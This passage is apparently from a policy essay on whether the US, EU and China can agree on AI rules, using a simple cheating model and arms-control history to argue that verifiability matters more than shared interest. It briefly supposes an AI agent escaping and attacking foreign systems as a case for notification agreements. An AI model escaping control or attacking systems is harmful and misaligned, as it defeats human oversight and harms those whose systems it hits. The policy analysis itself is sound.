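Supporters of application-focused rules expect agreement to be easier on products than on models. The comparison supports this for hidden markings and sexual deepfakes, but not for AI companions or politics, where regulating the application means deciding how people should live and what they may read. Agreement on low-stakes subjects can also be slow because nobody is in a hurry. American and European medicines inspectors all wanted clean factories, but they took 19 years to start relying on each other's inspections.

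The opposing argument is that catastrophic risks give even enemies a reason to cooperate, since an engineered virus would spread across borders. Official documents suggest that the three recognise similar dangers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI assistance with chemical and biological weapons. California's SB 53 and China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework cover much the same risks.

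A shared interest is not enough if each side can cheat unobserved. Let G be what a government gains by breaking a promise, L what it loses if the others find out and the agreement collapses, and q the chance that they find out. A government that looks only at these gains and losses keeps its promise if:

q × L > G

For a labelling rule, the gain from cheating (G) might be 1 and the loss if caught (L) only 5, but the chance of detection (q) is close to 1 because anyone can inspect a file, so governments comply. For a limit on training powerful models, G might be 50 and L 100. If q is 20%, the expected loss is only 20, so the government cheats. Doubling the shared interest, so that L is 200, raises the expected loss to 40, which is still less than G. Raising q above 50% would be enough to deter cheating even if L stayed at 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better inspection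 can matter more than a stronger shared interest.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which outsiders could detect fairly well. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. In 1972 they joined a ban on biological weapons that had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

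Secret training runs resemble the biological weapons programme more than the atmospheric tests, because an outsider would need access to data centres, and perhaps to weights, to know what a developer was doing. Some promises about models are much easier to check. Governments could agree to warn one another when an AI agent escapes and attacks foreign systems, since the victim will often notice the attack anyway. They could also require developers to test models for help with biological weapons before publishing the weights. Any government could then download the model and repeat the test. By then it would be too late to recall the model, but the expectation of being caught would give developers and governments a reason to test properly. China would give up more than the United States under such a rule, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so it would probably want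 something in return, most obviously looser chip controls.
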